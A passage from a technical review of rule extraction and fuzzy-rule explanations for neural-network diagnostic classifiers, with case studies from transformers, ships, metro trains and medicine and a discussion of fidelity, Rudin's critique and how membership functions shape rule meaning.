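| Overheating, 300 to 700 °C | Below 0.1 | Above 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Overheating above 700 °C | Below 0.2 | Above 1 | Above 4 |

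These are crisp rules, and as is common with ranges set by hand, some overlap and others leave gaps between them. A sample with the ratios 1.5, 0.3 and 3 fits both the low-energy and the high-energy discharge, while one with 0.3, 2 and 3 fits no row.

Miranda and Castro (2005), in *Improving the IEC table for transformer failure diagnosis*, trained a neural network on this problem and converted it into fuzzy rules. The rules gave better diagnoses than the IEC table, and so did a new table that the researchers derived from them. Silva describes a system with seven hidden units, which Miranda and Castro published the same year. The mathematical conversion gave seven curves for each ratio, which were hard to read, so the researchers approximated the curves with five triangular words. The full grid of these words has 5³ = 125 rules, which were right on 97.84% of the test cases but are a lot to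 check.

Silva reduced the number to five by starting from a different network, a self-organising map. The map is a grid of 64 units, each storing a value for each of the three ratios. For every training case, the program finds the unit with the closest values and shifts the values of that unit and its neighbours on the grid slightly towards those of the case. Similar cases therefore end up on neighbouring units. Silva labelled each unit with the most common fault among its cases, chose one representative unit per fault, and used its three values as the centres of three fuzzy conditions. One resulting rule is that if acetylene/ethylene is around 0.03 (low), methane/hydrogen is around 1.67 (medium) and ethylene/ethane is around 0.55 (low), then the transformer is overheating below 300 °C. This rule fits the corresponding row of the IEC table.

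Silva used data on 309 faulty transformers from the IEC's publication, a Brazilian electricity company and the literature, with 234 for training and 75 for testing. Silva also merged the two hotter kinds of overheating into one class.

| Method, on the 75 test cases | Right | Wrong | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC table | 61 (81.3%) | 0 | 14 |
| Five fuzzy rules | 71 (94.7%) | 4 | 0 |
| Crisp rules from the same intervals | 61 (81.3%) | 9 | 5 |

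The fuzzy rules were more accurate than the IEC table, but the table never gave a wrong diagnosis. It gave no diagnosis for 39 of the 309 transformers. The fuzzy rules diagnosed 31 of these correctly and 8 incorrectly, and made no other errors. An electricity company could therefore keep the table and use the fuzzy rules only where the table gives no diagnosis, expecting about one in five of those extra diagnoses to be wrong.

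If an engineer reads the words in the rules as intervals with sharp limits, as in the last row, nine diagnoses are wrong and the advantage over the IEC table disappears. The difference comes from the gradual curves, which the wording leaves out.

Silva also reports 100% correct diagnoses for a version that may name two faults and counts as right if either is correct. It named two faults in 16 of the 75 test cases. The liver studies used the same kind of looser criterion.

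Both versions compute the diagnosis as no engineer would, by numbering the faults from 1 to 5 and averaging the fault numbers of the rules that fire, weighted by firing strength. If a sample fired only the rules for hotter overheating (2) and low-energy discharge (4), and fired them equally, the average would be 3, the number for partial discharge. Silva accepts the averaging on the condition that neighbouring numbers stand for related faults. Miranda, Silva and Castro had published the method a year before the thesis, in *Transformer failure diagnosis by means of fuzzy rules* (2012).

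### A simulated frigate

Simulation can make up for a shortage of recorded faults, but it can also overrepresent them. In *Explainable Predictive Condition-based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Systems using Fuzzy Logic*, Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues (2026) used a simulator of a frigate's propulsion plant that provides readings for 51 levels of compressor wear, 26 levels of turbine wear and nine ship speeds, or 11,934 states in all. The compressor's condition is a coefficient that falls from 1 to 0.95, and the researchers count it as degraded below 0.98. By that definition, 30 of the 51 levels, and so 59% of the states, are degraded. On a real ship, most readings would come from a healthy compressor.

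The team trained a deep neural network and compared it with six other classifiers using fivefold cross-validation. The table gives the accuracy of five of the seven classifiers.

| Classifier | Compressor | Turbine |
|---|---|---|
| M-NCA, a network that compares a case with similar known cases | 99.74% | 99.58% |
| Support vector machine | 99.37% | 99.30% |
| The team's network | 99.24% | 98.91% |
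| Random forest | 98.20% | 98.15% |
| Single decision tree | 96.81% | 91.78% |

The network and M-NCA differ by half a point on the compressor, or about 60 states, which is too little to matter if the explanations are good. The high scores are less impressive than they look, because the simulated states form a regular grid, and almost every test state closely matches a training state with the same speed and a wear coefficient that differs by 0.001. A real compressor will also differ from the simulated one in ways that cross-validation on the grid cannot reveal.

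All these figures describe the network, but the rules come from a separate step. To explain each case, the program collects similar cases, records the network's diagnoses of them, and fits a small fuzzy decision tree to those diagnoses. Every path through the tree becomes a rule, such as "if the compressor's outlet temperature is high, then the compressor is degraded". The network also contains a layer of fuzzy units, but nobody can put these units into words because they work on numbers computed by earlier layers instead of on sensor readings.

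Kalogeropoulos and colleagues do not report how often the tree agrees with the network. The closest substitute is the confidence printed beside each rule, which they compute from the network's predictions instead of the true classes. In their examples it ranges from 0.56 to 0.97, and it is 0.61 for the rule above. Among the similar cases that fire this rule, weighted by firing strength, the network therefore classified about four in ten as healthy. A mechanic would have little basis for treating the rule as the network's reason for the alarm.

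A companion paper, *Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and Iakovidis, 2026), tests the explanations, but on artificial data for which the researchers knew which features mattered. The fuzzy trees picked the right features with average agreement above 90%. A tree can use the right features and still give the wrong verdict, for instance by placing "high" at the wrong temperature.

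The companion paper also argues that its rules fit known physics, because fouling in the compressor and turbine raises fuel consumption and exhaust temperature. This check is weak because the data came from a simulator whose equations already contain the physics, so a network that learned the simulator well should reproduce it. Of the two printed examples, the degraded case also burns slightly less fuel than the healthy one (1.762 against 1.828 kilograms per second).

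### Two failures on the Porto metro

The Porto data are real and contain two known failures of the air unit, an air leak on 4 June 2022 and an oil leak that began on 11 July. Two examples are too few to train a classifier, so Jakobs and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. They trained it only on the weeks before June, when the unit was healthy. The network rebuilds readings poorly when they differ from those weeks, so a large error serves as a warning.

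Every five minutes, the program feeds in the last half hour of readings. It marks this window as unusual if the error is more than three times the 99th percentile for normal windows. To avoid alarms over brief disturbances, it keeps a running value that moves 15% of the way towards 1 after an unusual window and 15% of the way towards 0 after a normal one. The alarm sounds when the value passes 0.5. Starting from 0, the value reaches 0.48 after four unusual windows in a row and 0.56 after five, so a fault must persist through five windows to set off the alarm.

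The alarm for the air leak came at 8:43, and the train's own low-pressure warning came at 11:26. For the oil leak, the alarm came more than two days before the warning. There were no false alarms. The researchers had no other failures on which to choose the 15% and the factor of three, and they say that using validation data with real failures would have been more thorough. Detecting both failures is encouraging, but two cases leave the rate of missed failures on other trains almost unknown.

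Earlier work on these trains had tried to predict the size of the autoencoder's error from each second of readings, which gave complicated rules. Jakobs and colleagues instead described each half hour by the minimum, maximum, mean and variance of every sensor, and fitted decision trees to predict only whether there was an alarm. The rule for the air leak became "the highest airflow in the half hour exceeds 16.05 cubic metres per hour", and the rule for the oil leak was the same but with a threshold of 16.18.

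Such a rule is excellent for raising an alarm but poor as a diagnosis, because the same condition covers both leaks and a mechanic cannot tell from it which one to look for. The thresholds are also arbitrary. A single rule for both failures put the limit at 9.58, but Jakobs and colleagues point out that 9.59 would do just as well, because airflow in normal operation is far below either value. They conclude that these numbers don't show at what point a part breaks.

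The airflow sensor is too expensive to fit on every train, so the team also looked for rules without it. The rule for the air leak then became "oil temperature above 72.16 °C" and the rule for the oil leak, apart from one window, "compressor pressure above 10.61 bar". These rules fit the alarms perfectly because the program grows its trees until they do. But the autoencoder still received the airflow readings and appears to have relied on them heavily, so the new rules describe when the alarm sounded but do not explain why. They may still help an engineer equip a cheaper train.

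### Rules and reports that come from people and language models

Many plants still rely on rules that engineers write themselves. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) worked with 118 such rules for 16 types of equipment, including boilers, chillers and air-handling units in buildings. Engineers and a rules committee developed them over several years from the guidelines of ASHRAE, the American professional society for heating and cooling. A rule might raise an alert if a temperature stays above 80 °F for two hours. The monitoring system checks exactly this condition, so the rule fully explains why it raised the alert, even if the rule fits a particular building badly.

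The rule does not determine the repair, because the cause might be a blocked valve or a slipping belt, and a technician has to decide which to inspect. De Silva and colleagues turned the rules and their recommended actions into 6,690 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 29 language models. The best model scored 73.6%, and nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on a sample of the questions.

To test whether the best model used the rule, the researchers inverted the rule's conditions so that the original repair no longer applied. The model still chose that repair 63% of the time, so its advice depended more on the rule's topic than on the condition that had fired.

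Two other designs from 2026 connect the text to the verdict more tightly. In *A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks*, Le, Ma and Straccia (2026) use a neural network to assign a camera image of a sewer pipe a degree from 0 to 1 for each of 14 standard defect codes. Nineteen fixed fuzzy rules then compute the severity of the damage from these degrees. The rules came from a decision tree trained on codes that inspectors had assigned. If the severity is wrong, an engineer can see which rule produced it and from which codes, but the method doesn't explain why the network found a given defect in the image.

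This arrangement was also more accurate than a network that predicted severity directly from the image. However, five language models assigned the severity labels from the inspectors' notes, so the rules reproduce the models' ratings. Some codes were also very rare, and the rarest had only 20 examples among the 3,244 images.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, use a language model only to write the report. A neural network first uses vibrations to classify the wear of a milling machine's cutting tool into one of three states. The program then records this classification, the network's confidence, a second classifier's result, a flag for human review, a code for the recommended action, and the five most influential features with their trends. The language model receives this record but not the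 vibration data.

| Text | What ties it to the verdict |
|---|---|
| Engineer-written building rule | The monitoring system applies it to raise the alert |
| Sewer and transformer rules | They compute the verdict, in the sewer case from a network's defect scores |
| Circulating-water rules | They restate the network's boxes |
| Naval and Porto rules | A program fits them afterwards to the network's verdicts |
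| Tool-wear report | A language model writes it around a finished verdict |

The language model writes the sentences that connect the evidence to the recommendation, so the tool-wear report can state the correct verdict and still give a poor reason for it. Chen and colleagues found the report's facts consistently accurate with three different language models. Experienced machining engineers, who rated reports without knowing their source, preferred the language model's reports to those from a basic template that put the same data into fixed sentences. A template that organised the evidence more fully made up most of the difference. A plant could therefore get most of the benefit from fixed sentences, which cannot add a reason that the record does not contain.

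## How closely do extracted rules match the network, and is it better to learn rules directly?

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules and the network agree. It is simple to calculate, although Kalogeropoulos and colleagues did not report it for their naval rules. Choosing the cases is harder, because the same rules can score high on one set and low on another.

Suppose an engineer compares a network with its extracted rules on 1,000 compressors, of which 980 are ordinary and 20 have a rare bearing fault. The network and the rules agree on 970 of the ordinary compressors but on only 5 of the faulty ones. Fidelity is 97.5% overall but 25% for the bearing fault, and it would be about 62% on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define fidelity as an average over a distribution of cases, so a figure for one hospital's patients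 may not hold at a hospital with older or sicker ones.

Rules may also cover only some cases. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list completeness, the share of cases to which a rule applies, as a separate measure. If a researcher computes fidelity only on the covered cases, rules that don't cover the difficult patients will look better than they are.

### Short rules that beat their own network

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) tested rules on unusual patients. They used measurements from images of breast tumour cells, heart disease records pooled from five collections, and a large American health survey on diabetes. In each dataset they separated typical patients, whose numerical measurements all lie in the middle of the distribution, from extreme patients. They used three cutoffs, which put 80%, 90% or 95% of the data in the typical group. They trained the networks,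 which had two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, only on typical patients.

A genetic algorithm produces the rules by evolving a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations. It scores each set by the share of cases on which it agrees with the network, so the search directly maximises fidelity. A second version also counts the conditions in each set and favours sets that no other set beats on both fidelity and shortness. If several rules apply to a patient, the program adds up the numbers attached to each class and picks the class with the highest total. A default rule classifies patients no other rule covers.

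The preference for shortness cut the average rule set for breast cancer from between 39 and 73 conditions, depending on the split, to between 1.5 and 2.5, so some rule sets were a single threshold plus the default. The heart rules shrank from 75 or more conditions to between 5 and 7, and the diabetes rules from over 100 to between 6 and 14.

Kodavanti and colleagues report how often the network and the rules each match the true diagnosis, but not how often they match each other. With two classes, the accuracies set limits on fidelity, as the first section showed. The last column below gives those limits for the short rules, calculated from accuracies averaged over ten runs.

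| Data, share counted as typical | Patients | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 95% | Typical | 90.2% | 88.5% | 78.7–98.3% |
| Heart disease, 95% | Extreme | 71.9% | 84.4% | 56.3–87.5% |
| Breast cancer, 80% | Typical | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, 80% | Extreme | 75.9% | 92.5% | 68.4–83.4% |
| Breast cancer, 95% | Typical | 92.5% | 91.8% | 84.3–99.3% |
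| Breast cancer, 95% | Extreme | 98.7% | 93.0% | 91.7–94.3% |

On the extreme heart patients in the table, the network misclassified 28.1% and the rules extracted from it only 15.6%, so the rules must have contradicted the network on at least one such patient in eight. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that short rules extrapolate better because they capture general principles. The higher accuracy is useful to a hospital that wants a classifier, but the disagreement is a serious defect for a doctor who wants to understand the network. At least four in ten of the network's errors are missing from the rules, so a doctor who read the rules to learn when to distrust the network would get no warning of them.

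The rules do not always outperform the network. When 95% of the breast cancer data was counted as typical, the network was 5.7 points better on the extreme patients, and on the diabetes data the two were within a point of each other. The networks also used standard training settings, and more carefully designed ones might have handled extreme values better.

Kodavanti and colleagues then tested rule extraction for a hospital that has the network but no longer has the patient records. They drew each feature at random between its lowest and highest value, recorded the network's outputs for these artificial patients, and evolved rules from them, without the preference for short rules. These rules were on average 3 points less accurate than rules evolved in the same way on real patients. The loss was at most 2.9 points on the diabetes data but reached 6.5 on heart disease and 7.5 on breast cancer.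 As with TREPAN's generated patients, some of the conditions probably reproduce how the network classifies combinations of values that no real patient has.

### Proving that a rule holds

A rule and a network that agree on 300 randomly chosen cases could still disagree on about one case in a hundred, so a safety authority might want a proof of agreement instead. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied how hard such proofs are for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so for any input it is either on or off.

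A program can check a rule by looking for a counterexample. For example, a unit might output x₁ + x₂ − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the rule might be "if x₁ and x₂ are at most 0.5, then the output is 0". A counterexample would need x₁ + x₂ to be greater than 1, which is impossible when both are at most 0.5, so the rule holds. If the rule allowed x₁ up to 0.6, the inputs 0.6 and 0.5 would be a counterexample, with an output of 0.1.

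In a larger network, a program can likewise check each pattern of on and off units separately. For a fixed pattern, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods quickly determine whether a counterexample exists. But the number of patterns can double with every added unit, so the 48 hidden units of a NeuroRule network have 2⁴⁸ conceivable patterns, about 280 trillion.

Wurm proved that checking such a rule is co-NP-complete. A problem is in the class co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here that proof is the pattern of units in which a counterexample exists. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a method that was fast for all networks and rules would give a fast method for every problem in co-NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Wurm's proof translates into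 a network the standard logic puzzle of deciding whether some choice of yes/no values satisfies a given list of clauses. The network's output reaches 1 if and only if such a choice exists, so the rule "if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

The result covers threshold rules, M-of-N rules and fuzzy rules. Wurm reads fuzzy rules as statements about direction, turning "if x₁ is big, the output is big" into "raising x₁ never lowers the output". This version leaves out the membership functions, so proving it would not confirm any particular meaning of "big".

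A certification authority therefore cannot expect a complete proof for every network within a reasonable time. However, the result concerns the worst case, and Wurm ran no experiments. A network with ten ReLU units has at most 1,024 activation patterns, which a computer can check one by one, and larger networks may also be manageable if most patterns never occur. A manufacturer could also prove a few safety-critical rules instead of a full description. The tests by Hayashi and Thrun avoid the difficulty by accepting only correct rules, though they may fail to confirm some correct ones.

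Another of Wurm's theorems shows that no finite list of threshold or M-of-N rules can exactly determine a ReLU network's output unless that output is constant, because a slightly different network can always satisfy the same rules. The theorem concerns the network's numerical score, so rules can still determine the class, as they do for DIMLP networks.

### Conditions that usually suffice and conditions that always do

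A doctor treating one patient may only need to know which of the patient's values led to the classifier's decision. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) look for a short rule, called an anchor, that applies to that case. When the rule holds, the classifier gives the same class at least 95% of the time, whatever the other features are. For a model that predicts loan failures, one anchor is that a credit score of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan".

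Like Fidex, the program starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time. To test a candidate rule on tabular data, it keeps the features in the rule fixed, fills in the rest from other people's records, and runs the classifier on the results. It spends most of its samples on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, and stops when a rule passes the 95% threshold with high confidence. If several rules pass, it chooses the one that applies to the most cases. Ribeiro and colleagues chose local rules because the user of a global surrogate cannot tell where it is faithful to the classifier, whereas an anchor applies only if all its conditions hold.

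The 95% depends on which records the program uses to fill in the other features. An anchor could hold for 96 of 100 sampled patients and fail for the only four with kidney disease. A doctor would then be wrong to rely on it for another patient with kidney disease, even though it met the 95% threshold.

Another line of work requires the conditions to guarantee the verdict for every possible combination of the other features. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva translate the classifier into logic and use an automated reasoner to check whether an explanation meets this requirement. If it does not, they call it optimistic. In one example, a classifier correctly labels a pit viper a reptile, and Anchors explains the verdict by saying that the animal has no hair, gives no milk, has teeth and has no fins. These four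 features do not guarantee the verdict, since most frogs have them too. The program repairs the explanation by finding a set of the viper's features that does guarantee it, changing the original as little as possible. The repaired explanation is longer but holds for every possible animal.

That guarantee also covers combinations that never occur, such as an animal with feathers and fins, so a logically sufficient explanation may need conditions that make no difference in practice. The guarantee requires access to the classifier's internals and a reasoner that can handle them. Wurm's result suggests this will become hard for large networks. For a small diagnostic classifier with a dozen features, the stricter method looks feasible and gives an engineer an explanation that holds even for unusual machines.

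### Matching verdicts for different reasons

Rules with perfect fidelity can still use different features from the classifier. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features that always have the same value. The classifier tests whether the second is at least 0 and the rule tests whether the first is, so they agree on every case that can occur. Two temperature sensors on the same pipe would behave like this until one of them drifted. The classifier and the rule would then be using different readings. The Porto rules that replaced airflow with oil temperature and pressure have the same weakness.

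Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested how people react to such rules, using American bail decisions instead of diagnoses. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a program should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted it to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. They then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the wanted features. They extracted three rule sets from it and showed each of 41 students either one rule set or the classifier itself.

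| What the students saw | Fidelity | Students who would trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the wanted features only | 98.2% | 88% |

The rule sets without race and gender could still match the classifier because features such as home ownership or marital status can act as proxies for them. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between about 10% and 70% or more is too large to be due to chance. The experiment shows that a high fidelity figure would not reveal that rules are misleading, but it does not show how often ordinary extraction produces such rules, because the researchers designed these to mislead. Of six other participants who could ask for different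 rule sets, such as one organised by race, only one trusted the classifier.

### Rudin's case for learning the rules directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, nobody should explain a black box after the fact, and recommends building a readable classifier from the start. Some of the premises in her argument are stronger than others.

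If a short set of rules matched the network everywhere, a hospital could use the rules and discard the network. But an exact rule set for a large network might have thousands of rules, which would be no easier to read than the network's weights.

A surrogate that is sometimes wrong can still be used if the program runs both the network and the rules on each new patient. When their diagnoses differ, the program can withhold the explanation and alert the doctor. Rudin's example of a surrogate that agrees with the classifier 90% of the time, so that a tenth of its explanations are wrong, is therefore not a sufficient argument against all surrogates. However, this check can't detect cases where the network and the rules reach the same diagnosis for different reasons.

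**A surrogate can use features that the classifier does not.** Rudin cites COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model that included race to the program's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, could explain the pattern. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment also supports the premise that a surrogate and its classifier can use different features, since their rules hid the classifier's real dependence on race.

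**On data with a few meaningful features, readable models are about as accurate.** The recommendation depends on this empirical premise. Rudin reports that when her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more by understanding the results and correcting the data. Ribeiro and colleagues object that almost no readable rule system works on text or images. That objection is relevant to sewer photographs but hardly to a table of 13 heart measurements.

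EVOTER, the program on which NeuroRule builds, evolves rules directly from the true diagnoses, so it can be used to test the empirical premise. Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022) found in *EVOTER* that five conditions classified 98% of breast tumours correctly, against 99% for a random forest with about 2,000 decision points. Kodavanti and colleagues then made 18 comparisons between EVOTER and rules that imitate a network, covering typical and extreme patients in all three splits of each of their three datasets.

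With no limit on rule length, imitating the network gave higher accuracy in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Kodavanti and colleagues think that the network smooths out errors and accidents in the recorded diagnoses, leaving a cleaner pattern to learn. But these rule sets had between 39 and 197 conditions on average, too many for a doctor to use. When the program also favoured shorter rules, imitation was more accurate in only 8 of the 18, and the difference never exceeded 1.5 points. Imitation also did not reliably give shorter rules, since the directly evolved sets had fewer conditions in three of the nine settings.

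The short, directly evolved rules were less accurate than the network on typical patients in all nine settings, by 1.7 points on average and 4.7 at most. On extreme patients, they were more accurate than the network in seven of the nine settings. Kodavanti and colleagues appear to have picked each run's rule set by its accuracy on the typical test patients, so the true gap on those patients may be slightly larger.

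These results favour Rudin's view for this kind of data. If a hospital has labelled records and wants short rules, training a network first adds work without clearly improving accuracy. Extraction still makes sense if the records are gone, or if a network is already in use and somebody needs to find out what it does. A hospital that would lose 4.7 points by switching to rules might also reasonably keep the network.

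Rules learned directly can still be hard to read. Shahrzad and colleagues list 17 rules that predict the blood pressure of intensive-care patients half an hour ahead, and emergency physicians found them meaningful. The program applies the first rule that fits. Rule 3 predicts low pressure if the current average is below 72.75. Rule 12 makes the same prediction but requires the same condition and one more, so it can never apply. Rules 7 and 16 can never apply either.

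In a second example, a medical expert translated evolved rules about diabetes drugs into plain English. One condition for insulin is that the value for "aged 30 to 40" is at most 0.47 times the value for "aged 50 to 60". Both values are either 0 or 1, so only patients in their thirties fail the condition. The expert's version requires an age between 30 and 60, so unlike the original condition, it admits patients in their thirties and excludes younger and older patients. Such rules compute the verdict exactly, but that does not help a reader who misunderstands them.

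### Networks that are formulas

Rudin's choice between a network and a readable model is unnecessary if the network itself is readable. Leandro (2026) pursues this in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* using Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. In this logic, "not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is the larger of x + y − 1 and 0, and "x or y" is the smaller of x + y and 1.

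A unit computes exactly these operations if its weights are all −1, 0 or 1, it has the right bias, and its activation function sets sums below 0 to 0 and sums above 1 to 1. With two weights of 1 and a bias of −1, inputs of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.5, which is the value of "x and y". With a bias of 0, the same unit computes "x or y". The training program therefore pushes the weights towards whole numbers, a process Leandro calls crystallisation. If every unit ends up in one of these forms, the network can be written as an exactly equivalent formula, so fidelity is 100% for rare cases as well as typical ones.

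This answers the objection to surrogates in principle, but the results so far are weak. In tests on six datasets, the only formula that needed no approximation came from MONK-3, an artificial puzzle about robots. That formula, "not (body shape or jacket colour)", was 97.2% accurate in the best of ten runs. A more reliable training method always produced whole-number weights, but its units often did not match a logical operation. The program then had to substitute the closest formula, which may again differ from the network.

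Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses 5 of 22 features, including blocked vessels, blood pressure and maximum heart rate. It classified 85% of about 60 test patients correctly and detected 21 of the 24 who were ill. But the three training methods averaged 57% to 61% on this dataset, no better than calling every patient healthy. The method that Leandro credits with the formula scored exactly 60% in all ten reported runs, so the 85% cannot come from any of them and is best read as a single success picked out afterwards.

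The formula also uses "and" in a way that a doctor would not expect. It treats normal blood pressure, no abnormal heart tracing during exercise and no blocked vessels, taken together, as a sign of health. If each of these is true to degree 0.7, "and" gives only 0.1, so three fairly reassuring findings together count for almost nothing. A doctor can check the arithmetic by hand, but only if she knows how the formula calculates "and".

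## What do the words in a rule mean, and what does a rule leave out?

Leandro's heart formula can mislead a doctor who does not know how it calculates "and". The descriptive words in a rule can mislead too. The rule "if the outlet temperature is high, the compressor is degraded" helps an engineer only if the membership function for "high" gives high degrees of membership to the temperatures she would call high. This depends mainly on how the developers obtained the function.

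When an expert writes the rules, the words start out close to what the expert means. Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, describes an expert on dyeing polyester who predicted the strength of the colour with eight rules about temperature, time and dye concentration. If a program instead learns the curves that define the words from data, the expert only receives the finished model. Hüllermeier calls the interpretability of such learned models a myth. The program places the curves where they improve its predictions, whether or not any everyday word fits them, and outliers in the training data can shift them. Showing users the curves may overload them with technical detail, but showing only the words assumes that the words fit the curves.

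Even an expert's words change meaning with context. Duch and colleagues point out that "low" tyre pressure means something different for a bicycle and a truck. A pressure of 5 bar is ample for many bicycles but dangerously low for a heavy truck. They therefore distinguish words with the same curve in every rule from words whose curve can differ between rules. The second kind can shorten a rule set, but the reader has to look up the curve each time.

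### Conditions for readable rules

Developers usually try to meet four conditions when they define the words for a feature.

| Condition | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Each word is distinct | Two words cover almost the same measurements, so a reader sees a difference that hardly exists |
| The words cover the whole range | Some measurements fit no word, so no rule about that feature fires |
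| The words keep their order | "Medium" applies to lower temperatures than "low" |
| Each word has one clear peak | A rising temperature becomes high, then less high, then high again |

In *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005) regard earlier assumptions about the shape and overlap of curves as rather heuristic and propose a formal account. Its main idea is that relations between words must also hold between their curves. For example, "very high" implies "high", so a temperature that is very high to degree 0.7 must be high to at least degree 0.7.

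Curves that meet all four conditions can still be in the wrong place. Suppose a developer spreads "low", "medium" and "high" evenly over body temperatures from 30 to 45 °C, with peaks at 30, 37.5 and 45. A temperature of 40 °C is then medium to degree 0.67 and high only to degree 0.33, although a doctor would call it a high fever.

*An extensible six-step methodology to automatically generate fuzzy DSSs for diagnostic applications* (d'Acierno, Esposito and De Pietro, 2013) defines a fuzzy model as interpretable if its curves make sense as words, it has as few rules as possible, and each rule uses only some of the features. Rules and features are easy to count, so researchers often rely on the last two criteria. For example, *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules* (Fumanal-Idocin, Jamalifard and Andreu-Perez, 2026) allows at most 15 rules with three conditions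 each. *Building interpretable fuzzy models for high dimensional data analysis in cancer diagnosis* (Wang and Palade, 2011) measures interpretability only by the number of rules and conditions.

Short rule sets can be less accurate. Casillas, Cordón and colleagues describe interpretability and accuracy as usually contradictory requirements in *Interpretability Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in Fuzzy Modeling*. When Wang and Palade classified blood samples from women with and without ovarian cancer, accuracy was 86.7% with 36 rules, 78.0% with 16 and 63.8% with 8. Since 64% of all the samples came from women with cancer, the eight rules were probably no more accurate than labelling every sample as cancer.

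### How training changes the words

Many training programs move the curves that define the words slightly after each error, which can make two words nearly identical. Suppose "low" oil temperature peaks at 60 °C and "medium" at 80 °C, and each curve falls to 0 20 degrees from its peak. One rule is "if oil temperature is low and pressure is low, the machine is faulty", and another is "if oil temperature is medium and pressure is high, the machine is healthy". If most of the machines, faulty and healthy, run at about 70 °C, the program can make both rules fire more strongly by moving "low" up and "medium" down toward 70 °C.

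After many small training steps, "low" might peak at 69 °C and "medium" at 71 °C. A temperature of 70 °C is then both low and medium to degree 0.95. An engineer who reads the two rules would think that oil temperature helps to separate faulty from healthy machines, although only the pressure does. The peaks could even cross, because the training error does not depend on the order of the words. A developer can prevent both problems by making the program reject any step that would swap two peaks or push them too close together, though this loses some accuracy.

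Rule weights don't alter the curves but, as in the glucose example, they can change the result while the wording stays the same. Detlef Nauck and Rudolf Kruse showed in 1998 that changes to the membership functions can replace rule weights. Suppose the rule "if vibration is high, the bearing is damaged" has a weight of 0.4. A curve for "high" that never rises above 0.4 can replace the weight, so that even a severe vibration of 20 mm/s counts as high only to degree 0.4. If a second rule about high vibration has a weight of 1, it keeps the ordinary curve for "high", and the same word then has two meanings in one rule set.

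Nauck (2000), in *Adaptive Rule Weights in Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, therefore suggests that programs modify the curves directly instead of using weights. A reader who looks at the curves can then see every change. But moving a shared curve changes the meaning of its word in every rule that uses it, so two words can again end up with nearly the same meaning.

### Words that depend on the nearest cases

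The naval program of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues redefines its words for every case it explains. It finds the most similar cases and initially spaces the peaks of the curves evenly between the lowest and highest value among them. An outlet temperature of 580 °C is therefore the peak of "high" when the similar cases run from 570 to 580 °C, and the peak of "low" when they run from 580 to 590 °C.

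All the data come from one simulated frigate, so the meaning of "low" changes between operating states of the same ship. This can be sensible, because a compressor's outlet air is hotter when the ship goes faster, and a fixed "high" might describe every compressor on a fast ship. But the printed rule doesn't include the range that defines these words. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues print one healthy and one degraded case, with outlet temperatures of 577.6 and 582.7 °C, a difference of less than 1%. An engineer using her own idea of a high temperature would probably describe both the same way.

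The wording can also hide differences between rules. Two of the printed rules state, in exactly the same words, that the compressor is healthy if the outlet temperature is low and the gas generator speed is medium, but one has a confidence of 0.77 and the other 0.56. Each rule comes from a separate path through a decision tree, and two paths must differ somewhere. Either the translation into words lost the difference, or one of the rules contains a misprint. Either way, a mechanic whose compressor fits the description cannot tell which confidence applies.

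Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues define words such as "low" and "high" by ranking the available cases. A value in the lowest fifth is fully low, and membership in "low" then falls to 0 at the median. Membership in "high" rises from 0 at the median to 1 where the top fifth begins. Outliers hardly affect these curves, which is an advantage over curves based on the lowest and highest values.

The words still describe a case's position within a group. This suits the features in that work, such as how positive stroke patients' comments about their exercises are, because positivity has no clinical limit. It would be risky for blood pressure, because a patient with a systolic pressure of 140 would count as partly low in a clinic where half the patients are above 150.

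### Clinical labels on learned features

A network's internal features have no everyday names, so a developer who writes rules about them has to name them. In *Transfer learning with fuzzy decision support for multi-class lung disease classification*, Yadav, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained networks to sort chest X-rays into five conditions and "normal". They then applied 24 handwritten fuzzy rules to six features, F1 to F6, from the network's second-to-last layer. They do not explain how they reduced this layer's 256 units to six features.

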